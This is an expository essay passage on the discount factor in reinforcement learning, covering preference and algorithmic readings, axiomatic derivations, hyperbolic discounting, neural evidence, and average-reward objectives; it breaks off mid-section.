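# The discount factor in reinforcement learning: a preference of the agent or a device of the algorithm

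## What the discount factor does and the two ways to read it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future, so when γ is below 1, a later reward counts for less than an earlier one of the same size. A designer may include γ to specify how much later reward matters, or because the computation runs badly without it. The formula looks the same in both cases, but γ describes the agent's goals only in the first.

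### States, rewards and values

At each step the agent observes the state, a description of its surroundings, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a single number. The agent picks its actions by a rule called a policy, which may involve chance. The resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards is called a trajectory. Most of the theory assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

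Actions often pay off late. Brunskill (2026), in *Lecture 1*, of a Stanford course, gives saving for retirement as one example and finding a key in the video game Montezuma's Revenge as another. An agent that attended only to its next reward would do badly at both, so the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first part of an online introduction to the field, gives two versions of it. One is the plain sum over a limited number of steps:

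r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

The other goes on for ever and discounts:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The value function V(s) is the expected return from a state s under a given policy. The discounted return from now on equals the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step on, and values therefore obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over whatever is random in the policy and the environment. A state is worth the reward it brings plus γ times the worth of wherever the agent lands next. For the best possible policy the equation has the same form, except that the agent takes the action with the highest right-hand side:

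V*(s) = max over actions a of E[ r + γV*(s′) ]

Programs can compute these values exactly only in small problems. In larger ones, they learn estimates. A learned estimate of the value function is called a critic, and the component that chooses actions is called an actor. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines an actor-critic algorithm as one that has both.

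### How much γ takes away

Because the weights are powers of γ, small differences close to 1 matter a great deal.

| γ | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | 100 steps away | 1,000 steps away | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1,000 |

The effective horizon in the last column is 1/(1−γ), roughly the number of steps ahead that still count. It is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100, the same as a hundred such rewards without discounting. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) uses this sum as an upper bound on the discounted number of steps left before a system fails. Rewards beyond the horizon still carry some weight. At γ = 0.99, about 37 per cent of the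 total lies 100 or more steps away, so a large enough reward there can determine the agent's choice.

Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after a delay, and the task ends after either reward. At γ = 0.9, the larger reward is worth waiting for if the delay is at most 6 steps. At 0.99 the limit is 68 steps, and at 0.999 it is 692.

Discounting also gives an agent a reason to postpone penalties as long as it can. The DeepLearning.AI lecture *the return in reinforcement learning* compares a negative reward to a ten-dollar debt, which is better to pay in a few years than today. At γ = 0.99, postponing a penalty of 10 by 100 steps shrinks its effect on the return from 10 to about 3.7.

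### Two services to the computation

Researchers who have no interest in impatience also discount, partly because infinite sums cause trouble. Without discounting, a policy that earns 1 per step forever and a policy that earns 2 per step forever both have an infinite return, so comparing their returns doesn't show which is better. If γ is below 1 and no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, no return can exceed R_max/(1−γ) in absolute value. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this in a few lines. The rewards after step n add up to at most R_max·γⁿ⁺¹/(1−γ) in absolute value, and this remainder shrinks to zero as n grows, so the sum converges. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every return lies between −100 and 100, and all the rewards after step 1,000 together change it by at most about 0.004.

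The other reason is speed. Value iteration, a standard method for small problems, starts with an arbitrary guess at the value of every state. It then repeatedly sweeps through the states, replacing each state's value with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the best policy. If two guesses differ by at most d at any state, they differ by at most γd after one sweep, because the rewards are the same for both and the equation multiplies the guessed value of the next state by γ. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) writes it as ‖TK − TK′‖ ≤ γ‖K − K′‖, where K and K′ are the two guesses, T is the sweep and the bars measure the largest difference. Since a sweep leaves the true values unchanged, it multiplies the error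 of any guess by at most γ. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in error takes about 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, about 458 at 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999.

Both benefits have limits. The contraction argument assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action. When a neural network replaces the table, an update meant for one state also changes the values of others, and as François-Lavet and colleagues point out, the contraction no longer guarantees that the estimates converge. Sums can also stay finite without discounting. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) show in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* that their analysis carries over to γ = 1 when every trajectory is sure to end and no reward follows the end, as in many games and robot trials.

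Discounting also has a statistical benefit, which matters more in current practice than either proof. The further ahead a reward lies, the more random events come before it, and the noisier any estimate that includes it. A smaller γ gives distant rewards less weight, so the estimates vary less from sample to sample.

### A preference or a device

On the preference reading, the discount factor measures how much the agent, or its designer, cares about later reward. OpenAI puts this in everyday terms, "cash now is better than cash later", alongside the mathematical point about convergence.

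The formula comes from economics. In 1937 Paul Samuelson proposed the discounted utility model, in which a person ranks streams of consumption by adding up the utility of each period, weighted by (1/(1+ρ))ᵏ for a period k steps away. Here ρ is the person's discount rate and γ is 1/(1+ρ), so γ = 0.99 corresponds to a rate of about 1 per cent per step. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) describe in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* how this one number replaced a century of more detailed psychology. In 1834, John Rae had explained saving by the wish to leave something to one's heirs, the capacity for self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the excitement of immediate pleasure. Samuelson's model combines all of these into ρ.

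Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, and he disavowed any connection with welfare. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) argues that Samuelson's main aim was to measure utility on a scale where differences have a meaning, rather than to build a theory of choice over time, and that he used choices spread over time to make that measurement. He assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity".

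These disclaimers matter less for reinforcement learning than one might think, because the designer of an artificial agent writes its objective and may choose any γ. Economists use the formula to describe people, whose preferences exist before anyone writes them down, so their description can be false. It remains uncertain whether a given designer meant γ as part of the objective. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt about whether it will come, and "time preference" only for the preference for having the same utility sooner. A γ in a program might represent either of them, or neither.

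On the device reading, the discount factor is a setting of the algorithm, and the only question about it is how well the resulting policy scores. This reading comes from dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s to break a problem of many steps into a recursion over states. Discounting makes that recursion a contraction, which gives a programmer a reason to discount that has nothing to do with impatience. Units of time also support the device reading. In a robot controller that acts fifty times a second, an effective horizon of 100 steps is two seconds, and hardly anyone who wants a robot to walk cares mostly about its next two seconds.

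In *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015) use γ as a device of the algorithm. They trained a deep Q-network, a program that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, to play Atari video games. They started γ low and cut the gap between γ and 1 by 2 per cent after every 250,000 steps, until γ reached 0.99. For comparison, they trained the same program with γ fixed at 0.99, and judged both by points in the game. After 20 million steps, the average score in Q*bert was 13,031 with the rising γ and 7,960 with the fixed one, while in Breakout the two were about equal (356 and 363). They report faster learning in four of the five games, but the gain in Seaquest is doubtful. The average there was 6,095 with the rising γ and 4,072 with the fixed one, but two very good runs out of five account for the whole difference, and the other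 three scored below every run with the fixed γ. When they let γ rise past 0.99, scores fell sharply because the network overestimated the values. The goal was always points in the game, so raising γ changed the training method rather than what the agent was meant to prefer.

### A test for telling them apart

The objective discount factor (γ) appears in the score people ultimately use to judge policies, and it equals 1 if that score is a plain sum of rewards. The working discount factor (γ_w) is the one the algorithm uses in its calculations. In an actor-critic algorithm, γ_w can appear in the critic's value estimate, where it is written γ_C, and in the weight that the actor's update gives to later steps, where it is written γ_A.

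The two numbers often differ. According to Tang and colleagues, most applications are concerned with the undiscounted sum. In many simulated robot benchmark tasks, a run lasts 1,000 steps, but the most common γ_w is 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100. A reward at the end of the run has a weight of 0.00004 in the computation and 1 in the score. Raising γ_w to 0.999 would extend the horizon to the full run, but Tang and colleagues report that this rarely works well. They suggest this may be because the estimates become noisier or because the differences in value between actions become too small for a network to learn reliably.

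If changing γ should change which policy counts as best even with unlimited data and computation, then γ is part of the goal. Otherwise, it is part of the method.

The two readings differ in which policy they count as correct. Under either one, a program that computes with γ_w = 0.9 will move toward the policy that is best at 0.9, however much data it has. In the fork example, the agent chooses between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 after twenty steps. The later reward is worth 0.24 at γ = 0.9 and 1.64 at γ = 0.99, and waiting becomes the better choice above about 0.966. If the designer really wants reward discounted at 0.9, taking the 1 is correct, and more data won't change that. If the designer wants the largest undiscounted total, waiting is correct, and a program that takes the 1 because it computes with 0.9 has made an error. The designer may have accepted that error for steadier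 learning, but with unlimited data there would be no reason to.

In a maze without chance events, where the only reward is at the exit, every γ strictly between 0 and 1 makes the shortest route the best one. At γ = 1, all routes that reach the exit tie. The answer "no" in such a maze reflects the maze, so one has to ask the question about tasks where early and late reward compete. Tasks that never end also need care, because no amount of computation makes an infinite sum finite. A designer who rejects the preference reading there needs a different score, such as the average reward per step.

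Published work seldom says outright whether γ is a preference of the agent or a device of the algorithm. In the 2018 introduction by François-Lavet, Henderson and their co-authors, γ is one of the five components that define a decision problem, along with the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. OpenAI also lists five components, but the fifth is a distribution of starting states, and γ appears only in one of the two kinds of return. In the same text, OpenAI acknowledges that practitioners "blur the line" by setting up algorithms for the undiscounted return while estimating values with a discount. Manning's *concept discount factor in category reinforcement learning*, an excerpt from the textbook *Grokking Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presents γ in a single paragraph as both the importance of later rewards and a means of reducing variance, without distinguishing the two.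 A reader who sees "γ = 0.99" in a paper's list of settings therefore has to check how the results were scored. If they are game points or total reward per run, the 0.99 is a working discount factor, even if the paper's opening equations present it as part of the objective.

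## Discounting as a preference: axioms, and the chance of not surviving

The best argument for reading γ as a preference starts from choices and does not depend on algorithms. Suppose a person can rank streams of outcomes, and the ranking meets a few conditions that most people would accept. If only a sum with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on fits such rankings, then everyone who accepts the conditions has a discount factor, even if they have never thought about one. The economist Tjalling Koopmans supplied most of this argument in 1960.

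### Why the factor should be constant

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, started from a utility function over endless streams of consumption and made five assumptions about it. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives them in symbols. In words, they are:

- Continuity: a slight change to a stream changes its utility only slightly.
- Sensitivity: a change in the first period alone can change the utility of the whole stream.
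- No complementarity: the ranking of first-period outcomes doesn't depend on what comes later, and the ranking of what comes later doesn't depend on the first period.
- Stationarity: if two streams begin with the same outcome, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Boundedness: there is a best stream and a worst one.

Koopmans proved that these assumptions imply impatience, a preference for having the better outcome earlier, at least for "certain broad classes of programs". To get a constant γ, as HET Website explains, one must also assume that the utility of a stream is a sum with one term per period:

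w₀u(x₀) + w₁u(x₁) + w₂u(x₂) + …

Here x₀, x₁, … are the outcomes, u is the utility of an outcome and w₀, w₁, … are the weights of the periods. If two streams share x₀, their ranking depends on the weights w₁, w₂, w₃, …. If x₀ is removed and each later outcome moves up one period, the ranking depends on w₀, w₁, w₂, … instead. Stationarity requires the two rankings to agree for every such pair of streams, so both sets of weights must trade one period against the next at the same rate, which means w₂/w₁ = w₁/w₀, w₃/w₂ = w₂/w₁, and so on. If γ is this common ratio and w₀ is 1, the weights are 1, γ, γ², …. Boundedness requires γ to be below 1, because otherwise a good outcome repeated forever would have infinite utility.

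Critics mostly attack stationarity. In an example from the HET Website, stationarity requires someone who would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow to also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31, and many people don't. A γ of 0.5 satisfies the assumptions as well as 0.9999 does, so accepting them all gives a designer no reason to choose 0.99 in particular.

Robert Strotz also arrived at exponential discounting, with weights γᵗ, in 1955 by studying plans. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites his result that it is the only time-consistent rule among those that weight a reward by its delay from the present. Under a time-consistent rule, a plan preferred now is still preferred when its later steps arrive. Let D(t) be the weight of a reward t steps away. Today, the choice between a reward in t steps and a larger one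 in t + 1 steps depends on the ratio D(t+1)/D(t). After t steps, the same choice depends on D(1)/D(0). The two choices agree for all possible rewards only if the ratio is the same at every t, which makes D(t) equal to γᵗ.

Fedus and colleagues illustrate hyperbolic discounting with a stranger who offers a million dollars now or 1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million. If the choice is between a million in 365 days and 1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day. Hyperbolic discounting weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1+kt), which is consistent with both choices. With k = 0.2 per day, tomorrow's 1.1 million is worth about 917,000 dollars today, so the person takes the million. A year ahead, the two offers are worth about 13,500 and 14,800 dollars, so the person plans to wait. But when day 365 arrives, they will want the million instead. With a constant γ, the person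 makes the same choice on both dates, and prefers to wait whenever γ is above 0.909.

Strotz's result applies only to weights counted from the present. Someone who counts from a fixed date, such as the start of an episode, can use any weights without reversing a plan, because day 366 always has the same weight relative to day 365. But the right action in a given state then depends on the date as well as the state. Most reinforcement learning programs use the same policy in a state whenever it occurs, so their choice of action can't depend on the date.

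### A discount for every state and action

Koopmans's streams contain no chance events, but an agent's future usually does. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks what discounting follows from rational preferences when outcomes are random and the agent's actions affect them. He considers preferences over prospects, each a starting state paired with a policy to follow from there, and assumes that these preferences don't depend on the time or on earlier events.

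Four of his seven axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

1. Asymmetry: if one prospect is better than another, the second is not better than the first.
2. Negative transitivity: if p is not better than q, and q is not better than r, then p is not better than r.
3. Independence: adding the same chance of a third prospect to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the ranking.
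4. Continuity: if q lies between p and r, some gamble between p and r is better than q and another is worse.

A ranking that satisfies these four has a utility U for each prospect, and it ranks gambles by their average utility. The other three axioms concern behaviour over time:

5. Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: two policies that lead to the same behaviour from a state are equally good there.
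6. Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans for what to do after an action in the same way just before the action and just after it.
7. Horizon continuity: following one policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches, as n grows, the utility of following the first forever.

The discount comes out of the sixth axiom. Take a state s and an action a. Before acting, the agent ranks the possible later policies Π by U(s, aΠ), the utility of taking a and then following Π. After acting, it ranks them by the average of U(s′, Π) over the possible next states s′. Dynamic consistency makes the two rankings identical, including their rankings of gambles. Two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero point and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. One is therefore a constant plus a positive multiple of the other:

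U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

This is the Bellman equation, with the constant as the reward and the multiple as the discount. Pitis makes the argument separately for each state and action, so Γ need not be the same everywhere. A fixed γ below 1 satisfies all seven axioms, but so do many varying discounts.

Pitis gives an example of preferences that no fixed γ can express. An agent walks forever along a cliff with a low, a middle and a high path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. The table lists the utilities Pitis assigns to seven plans. The last column gives the plans' values at γ = 0.9, with rewards chosen so that these values equal his utilities for every plan that ends on the low path.

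| Plan | Assigned utility | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| From the middle, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| From the middle, wait one step, then jump | 70 | 70 |
| From the high path, jump twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| From the high path, wait one step, then jump twice | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |

The fixed γ gets the last two plans wrong and reverses their order. Longer delays show why. On the high path, the utilities of waiting 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps before descending are 70, 60, 55 and 52.5, so each extra step halves the distance to 50, the utility of staying forever. On the middle path, they are 80, 70, 61.25 and about 53.6, so each extra step removes an eighth of the distance to 0. A fixed γ would shrink both distances by the same fraction. The utilities fit if Γ is 0.5 for staying on the high path, 0.875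 for staying on the middle path and 0.9 for the other moves. With any fixed γ, the middle path is worth exactly 10 more than the high path.

The example depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. With γ = 0.9 and different rewards, waiting one step on the high path can be worth 69.8, jumping twice at once 72 and staying forever 50, which puts all seven plans in the right order. But in Pitis's numbers, a coin toss between staying on the high path forever and jumping twice at once is exactly as good as waiting one step, and with the new rewards the toss is worth only 61. A fixed discount is therefore enough for someone who cares only about the order of these seven plans, but someone who also accepts the axioms about gambles needs a variable one.

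Pitis's other main theorem makes the preference reading harder to apply. For every γ from 0 up to but not including 1, exactly one reward function gives the best policy and each action followed by that policy their true utilities:

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)]

Here U* is the utility of acting as well as possible from then on. At γ = 0, the reward is U*(s, a), and an agent that looks only at its next reward behaves perfectly. Perfect behaviour is compatible with any γ, as long as the reward changes to match. The choice of γ matters for agents that fall short of the best policy, as almost all do in hard problems. On the cliff, an agent that finds the low path does the right thing under any γ. But suppose an agent can only choose between staying high and jumping permanently to the middle path. The true utilities are 50 and −2, but at γ = 0.9 the discounted values are −30 and −20, so the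 agent jumps.

### Discounts above 1

Pitis's derivation allows Γ(s, a) to exceed 1, because horizon continuity requires only that the distant future count for less and less in the long run. Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had earlier derived the same recursion but bounded the discount by 1. They assumed that every sequence of states and actions has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. If Γ were above 1 for some action, putting that action in front of a sequence repeatedly would make the utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that some of these sequences can't happen, so an agent doesn't need preferences about them. For example, a chess program doesn't need a preference about playing e4 three times in a row with the same pawn.

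He supports the reply with a version of the cliff where the agent slips from the high path to the middle half the time it tries to stay, and where Γ for trying to stay is 1.2. If it slips, it jumps to the low path, which is worth 80 from the middle. The utility X of this policy satisfies

X = 25 + 1.2(0.5X + 0.5 × 80)

which gives X = 182.5. The sum would be infinite if the agent never slipped, but the probability of that is zero. In expectation, each further step on the high path multiplies what follows by 0.6, so the total stays finite even with a "discount" above 1.

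A factor of 1.2 is hard to call impatience. In Pitis's framework, Γ is the rate at which differences between futures before an action correspond to differences after it. Its size depends on comparing prospects that start in different states, a choice an agent never faces because it is always in one state. Pitis therefore imagines a designer who picks among prospects before knowing which state the agent will be in. If the designer has no firm views about such comparisons, Γ has no definite value.

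### Measuring the discount with gambles

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) looks for the exact conditions under which this is true. It treats goals as preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. It keeps the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms and adds one more, temporal γ-indifference.

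The new axiom concerns a transition t, meaning one observation and one action, placed in front of a history. It requires that placing t before two histories A and B multiplies the difference in how good they are by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues express this entirely through gambles. The agent must be indifferent between these two:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), or B with probability γ(t)/(1+γ(t));
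- t followed by B with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), or A with probability γ(t)/(1+γ(t)).

If γ(t) is 1, both gambles are fair coin tosses, and the agent doesn't care which history the extra transition delays. If γ(t) is 0.5, the probabilities are two thirds and one third. So one could, in principle, find someone's discount by changing the odds until they had no preference between the gambles.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r(t) for each transition such that the utility of t followed by a history h is r(t) + γ(t)u(h). The preferences determine γ(t), which can vary between transitions. A constant value below 1 gives ordinary discounting, a constant value of 1 gives an undiscounted sum of rewards, and a value of 0 marks the end of an episode. The upper limit of 1 is a separate choice, and if γ(t) may instead be any non-negative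 number, the new axiom is equivalent to the simpler one that putting the same transition in front of two options never changes their ranking.

That simpler requirement excludes some ordinary wishes. Suppose someone wants dinner to differ from lunch, so they prefer meat after fish and fish after meat. Whichever dinner they would prefer without lunch, one of the two lunches reverses that preference, which no γ(t) of 0 or more can do. Koopmans's ban on complementarity excludes the same wish. A designer can get around the problem by including the last meal in the description of each outcome, though this makes the state larger.

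When a designer holds the preferences and a separate agent does the learning, Bowling and colleagues let the designer multiply each reward by all the earlier discounts before passing it to the agent. The agent then maximises an undiscounted sum, because the rewards already include the designer's time preferences. An agent with γ = 1 could therefore be working for a very impatient designer, and one would have to look at how the designer computes the rewards to know. Research on variable discounts continues with *AdaGamma* (2026), which deals with state-dependent discounts, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), which deals with general discounting for risk-sensitive agents.

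### The chance of not surviving

An agent may also discount because it might not survive to collect later rewards. Suppose it survives each step with probability γ, whatever it does, and wants to maximize its undiscounted total reward. It collects the reward due in t steps only if it survives all t steps, which has probability γᵗ. Its expected total therefore equals the discounted return. Fedus and colleagues state that the two values are exactly equal for every policy, state and action. At γ = 0.99, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of dying at each step and can expect to collect 100 rewards, so the effective horizon is its life expectancy.

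A discount of this kind expresses a belief about the world, which can be wrong. If the real risk of dying is 0.1 per cent per step, an agent that uses γ = 0.99 gives up later rewards it would probably have received. The designer can correct this error by measuring survival, but no measurement could correct a preference for early rewards. The discount also differs from a device of the algorithm because more computing power gives no reason to remove it. But if the simulator already ends episodes at random at the right rate, adding the same γ counts the risk twice.

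This reading also explains why people might discount hyperbolically. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, starts from the hazard rate λ, the risk of losing the reward per unit of time. If λ is known and constant, the chance that the reward survives to time t is exp(−λt), so discounting is exponential with γ = exp(−λ). Experimental subjects instead discount as if the hazard rate fell with delay. Sozou showed that uncertainty about λ is enough to produce this pattern.

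Suppose the agent doesn't know λ and gives it an exponential prior with mean k, so that the probability density of λ is (1/k)exp(−λ/k). The chance of surviving to time t is the average of exp(−λt) over this prior:

s(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) exp(−λ/k) exp(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ exp(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ

The last integral equals 1/(1/k + t), so

s(t) = (1/k) · 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The result is exactly the hyperbolic weight. Other priors give other curves. A uniform prior on λ between 0 and k, for example, gives the weight (1 − exp(−kt))/(kt).

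The curve flattens because the longer the agent survives, the more evidence it has that the hazard is low. After surviving to time t, the agent's average estimate of the hazard is k/(1+kt). With k = 0.05, the estimate starts at 5 per cent per step and falls to 2.5 per cent after 20 steps and 0.5 per cent after 180. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.17, compared with 0.007 for an agent certain that the hazard is 5 per cent.

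An agent that reasons this way also keeps to its plans. In the stranger's offer with k = 0.2 per day, if the promise still stands on day 365, the person has learned that the stranger is fairly reliable. The chance that it lasts another day is then 74/74.2, or 99.7 per cent, so waiting for the 1.1 million is still better. The reversal occurs only if the person applies 1/(1+kt) afresh each day, as though the promise were new. Hyperbolic choices made on a single day therefore don't prove that someone is inconsistent, and an observer inferring their goals must know what they believe about the risk.

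### An agent built to discount hyperbolically

Fedus and colleagues built such an agent. The obstacle is that the usual learning methods depend on the Bellman equation, which holds for a constant γ but not for 1/(1+kt). They get around this with the identity

∫₀¹ γᵏᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

A hyperbolic discount function is an average of exponential ones, so an agent can learn a separate value function for each of many γs by standard methods and combine them in a weighted sum. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) showed that a collection of small agents, each with its own γ, discounts hyperbolically as a whole. Fedus and colleagues later implemented the idea in a single neural network with ten outputs, one for each γ, up to a maximum of 0.99.

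They tested it first in Pathworld, a task with a single decision. The agent chooses one of several paths, where path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. The agent trains with hyperbolic discounting and no hazard. At the start of each test episode, the program draws a hidden hazard rate from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, and the agent may die at any step. The test score is the undiscounted reward. The mean squared error of the agent's path values was 0.002 when its k matched the true one. With a single γ, the errors ranged from 0.566 to 2.809.

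The advantage is smaller than it appears from these figures. An agent with γ = 0.975 also chose the best path, so its errors in value did no harm in this task. The hyperbolic agent's error rose to 0.814, above that of the best single γ, when k was set to half its true value. When Fedus and colleagues drew the hazard from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235 and that of γ = 0.975 was 0.266. Pathworld also involves only one decision, so it can't be used to test what happens after the agent has survived for a while. The agent keeps k fixed, so in a longer task it would treat every step as the first and could reverse its plans.

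The more informative test used Atari games. Fedus and colleagues added hyperbolic discounting to Rainbow, a strong program in the deep Q-network family, and compared it with the original on 19 randomly chosen games, with three runs each. The hyperbolic version did better on 14. But it differed from Rainbow both in learning values for many γs and in acting on their hyperbolic combination. To separate these effects, they trained another version that learned the same set of values but chose its actions using a single fixed γ. It did about as well as the hyperbolic version, with no significant difference.

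Learning many horizons was therefore enough to produce the gain. Across all 60 games, the version that acts on a single γ scored higher than Rainbow on 39, lower on 18 and the same on three. It averaged 64,985 in Seaquest, compared with Rainbow's 11,792, and 889 in Private Eye, compared with Rainbow's 21,591, though such figures are uncertain with three runs per game. Fedus and colleagues describe learning the extra values as an auxiliary task, which a network learns alongside its main task because it improves the features the two tasks share.

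The two experiments support different readings of the discount. In Pathworld, the hyperbolic curve represents a correct belief about a danger the agent will meet, so it gives more accurate values. Atari games are scored in points and have little hazard of this kind, so Fedus and colleagues had no strong reason to expect a benefit from hyperbolic action. The extra γs there are devices of the algorithm rather than preferences of the agent, and nine of the ten have no direct part in choosing the action.

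### Many discount factors in one brain

The activity of dopamine neurons resembles the prediction error in reinforcement learning, the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it then learns or receives. The standard model uses one γ for all of these neurons. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports recordings from mice in two behavioural tasks, which showed that different neurons discount at different rates. The earlier workshop version (Masset, 2023) adds that a neuron with a high discount factor in one task tended to have a high one in the other, which suggests that the factor is a property of the cell rather than the task.

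Discounting also seems to vary with location in the brain. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in rats reflect different time horizons for future rewards across the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives much of its dopamine. The signals also become faster from the ventral part to the dorsolateral part.

Masset and colleagues present the variety of γs among neurons as a possible mechanism for the non-exponential discounting that humans and animals often show. An average of exponential curves with different γs is never exponential, but it is hyperbolic only for a particular mixture of γs. The animal's choices also depend on how much influence each neuron has on them, so a single neuron's γ is poor evidence of what the animal prefers. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* traces one such γ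 to the ratio of the positive part to the negative part of a circuit's response to stimulation. That γ is a physical property of the circuit, and one could measure it precisely without knowing whether the animal would wait for a larger meal.

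## A task that never ends: discounted reward against average reward

Some tasks, such as routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock or controlling the temperature of a data centre, have no natural end. The designer may not care whether a reward comes today or next month, but setting γ to 1 could make the sum of rewards infinite, so most designers keep γ below 1. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that this is a mistake in such continuing tasks. They propose maximising the average reward per step over the long run, which is finite without a discount.

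### Better in every state

Under discounting, a policy is usually defined as optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Two policies can be ranked this way only when one is at least as good as the other in every state. If each is better in some states, neither ranks higher, so the ranking is a partial order.

The gap does no harm in a small problem. Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus proved in 1959 that some policy has the highest value in every state, and a table with an entry for each state can hold that policy. A neural network with far fewer parameters than there are states usually can't. The agent then has to look for the best policy the network can represent, but none of those policies may be best in every state. Naik (2024) illustrates this in the lecture *Demystifying Discounting* with two policies, one better in states 1 and 2 and the other better in states 3 and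 4.

A concrete case needs only two states. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms that look identical to it, each with a left and a right button. In room A, the left button pays 1 and the right one nothing. In room B, the right button pays 1.5 and the left one nothing. Because the agent can't tell the rooms apart, it has to behave the same way in both. At γ = 0.5 the values are:

| Policy | Value from room A | Value from room B | Average reward per step |
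|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Always right | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Left in A, right in B (needs a table) | 2.33 | 2.67 | 1.25 |

Always pressing left is better from room A, and always pressing right is better from room B. Pressing at random gives values in between, so no policy available to the agent is best in both rooms. Average reward gives each policy a single number, which is higher for "always right" than for "always left".

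Naik and colleagues expect such conflicts in most large problems, but they don't arise in every problem or at every γ. In the two-room example, "always right" is better from both rooms once γ exceeds two thirds.

### Weighting states by how often the agent visits them

To rank all policies, one can combine the values of the states into a weighted average. For an agent that runs forever, the natural weight for a state s is d(s), the fraction of time the policy spends there. Under mild conditions these fractions don't depend on where the agent starts, and they reproduce themselves: if the agent's state follows the distribution d now, it also follows d one step later. With P(s, s′) as the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy, this means

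Σₛ d(s)P(s, s′) = d(s′)

Let r(s) be the expected reward in state s. The Bellman equation for the policy is

v(s) = r(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s, s′)v(s′)

Multiplying both sides by d(s) and adding over all states gives

Σₛ d(s)v(s) = Σₛ d(s)r(s) + γ Σₛ′ d(s′)v(s′)

The first sum on the right is the average reward, r̄. The sum on the left and the last sum on the right are the same number, J. So J = r̄ + γJ, and therefore

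J = r̄/(1−γ)

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so J ranks policies in the same order as average reward for any γ. In the two rooms, "always left" has J = (1.33 + 0.67)/2 = 1, which is 0.5/(1−0.5). An agent whose state follows d expects the reward r̄ at every future step, so discounting only rescales the total. Naik and colleagues note that any fixed weights with a finite sum would also only rescale it. This doesn't hold for the hyperbolic weights 1/(1+kt), because their sum is infinite.

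Sutton and Barto (2018) make the same argument in section 10.4 of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. The section is titled "Deprecating the Discounted Setting" in a draft of the book. If J is the objective, γ is purely a device of the algorithm.

### One reward now or two later

But many common algorithms don't maximise J. Q-learning, the method behind deep Q-networks, learns a value for each action in each state, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest value. Naik and colleagues show the consequences in a problem with one decision. In state 0, the agent can go left for an immediate reward of 1 or right for a reward of 2 after five steps.

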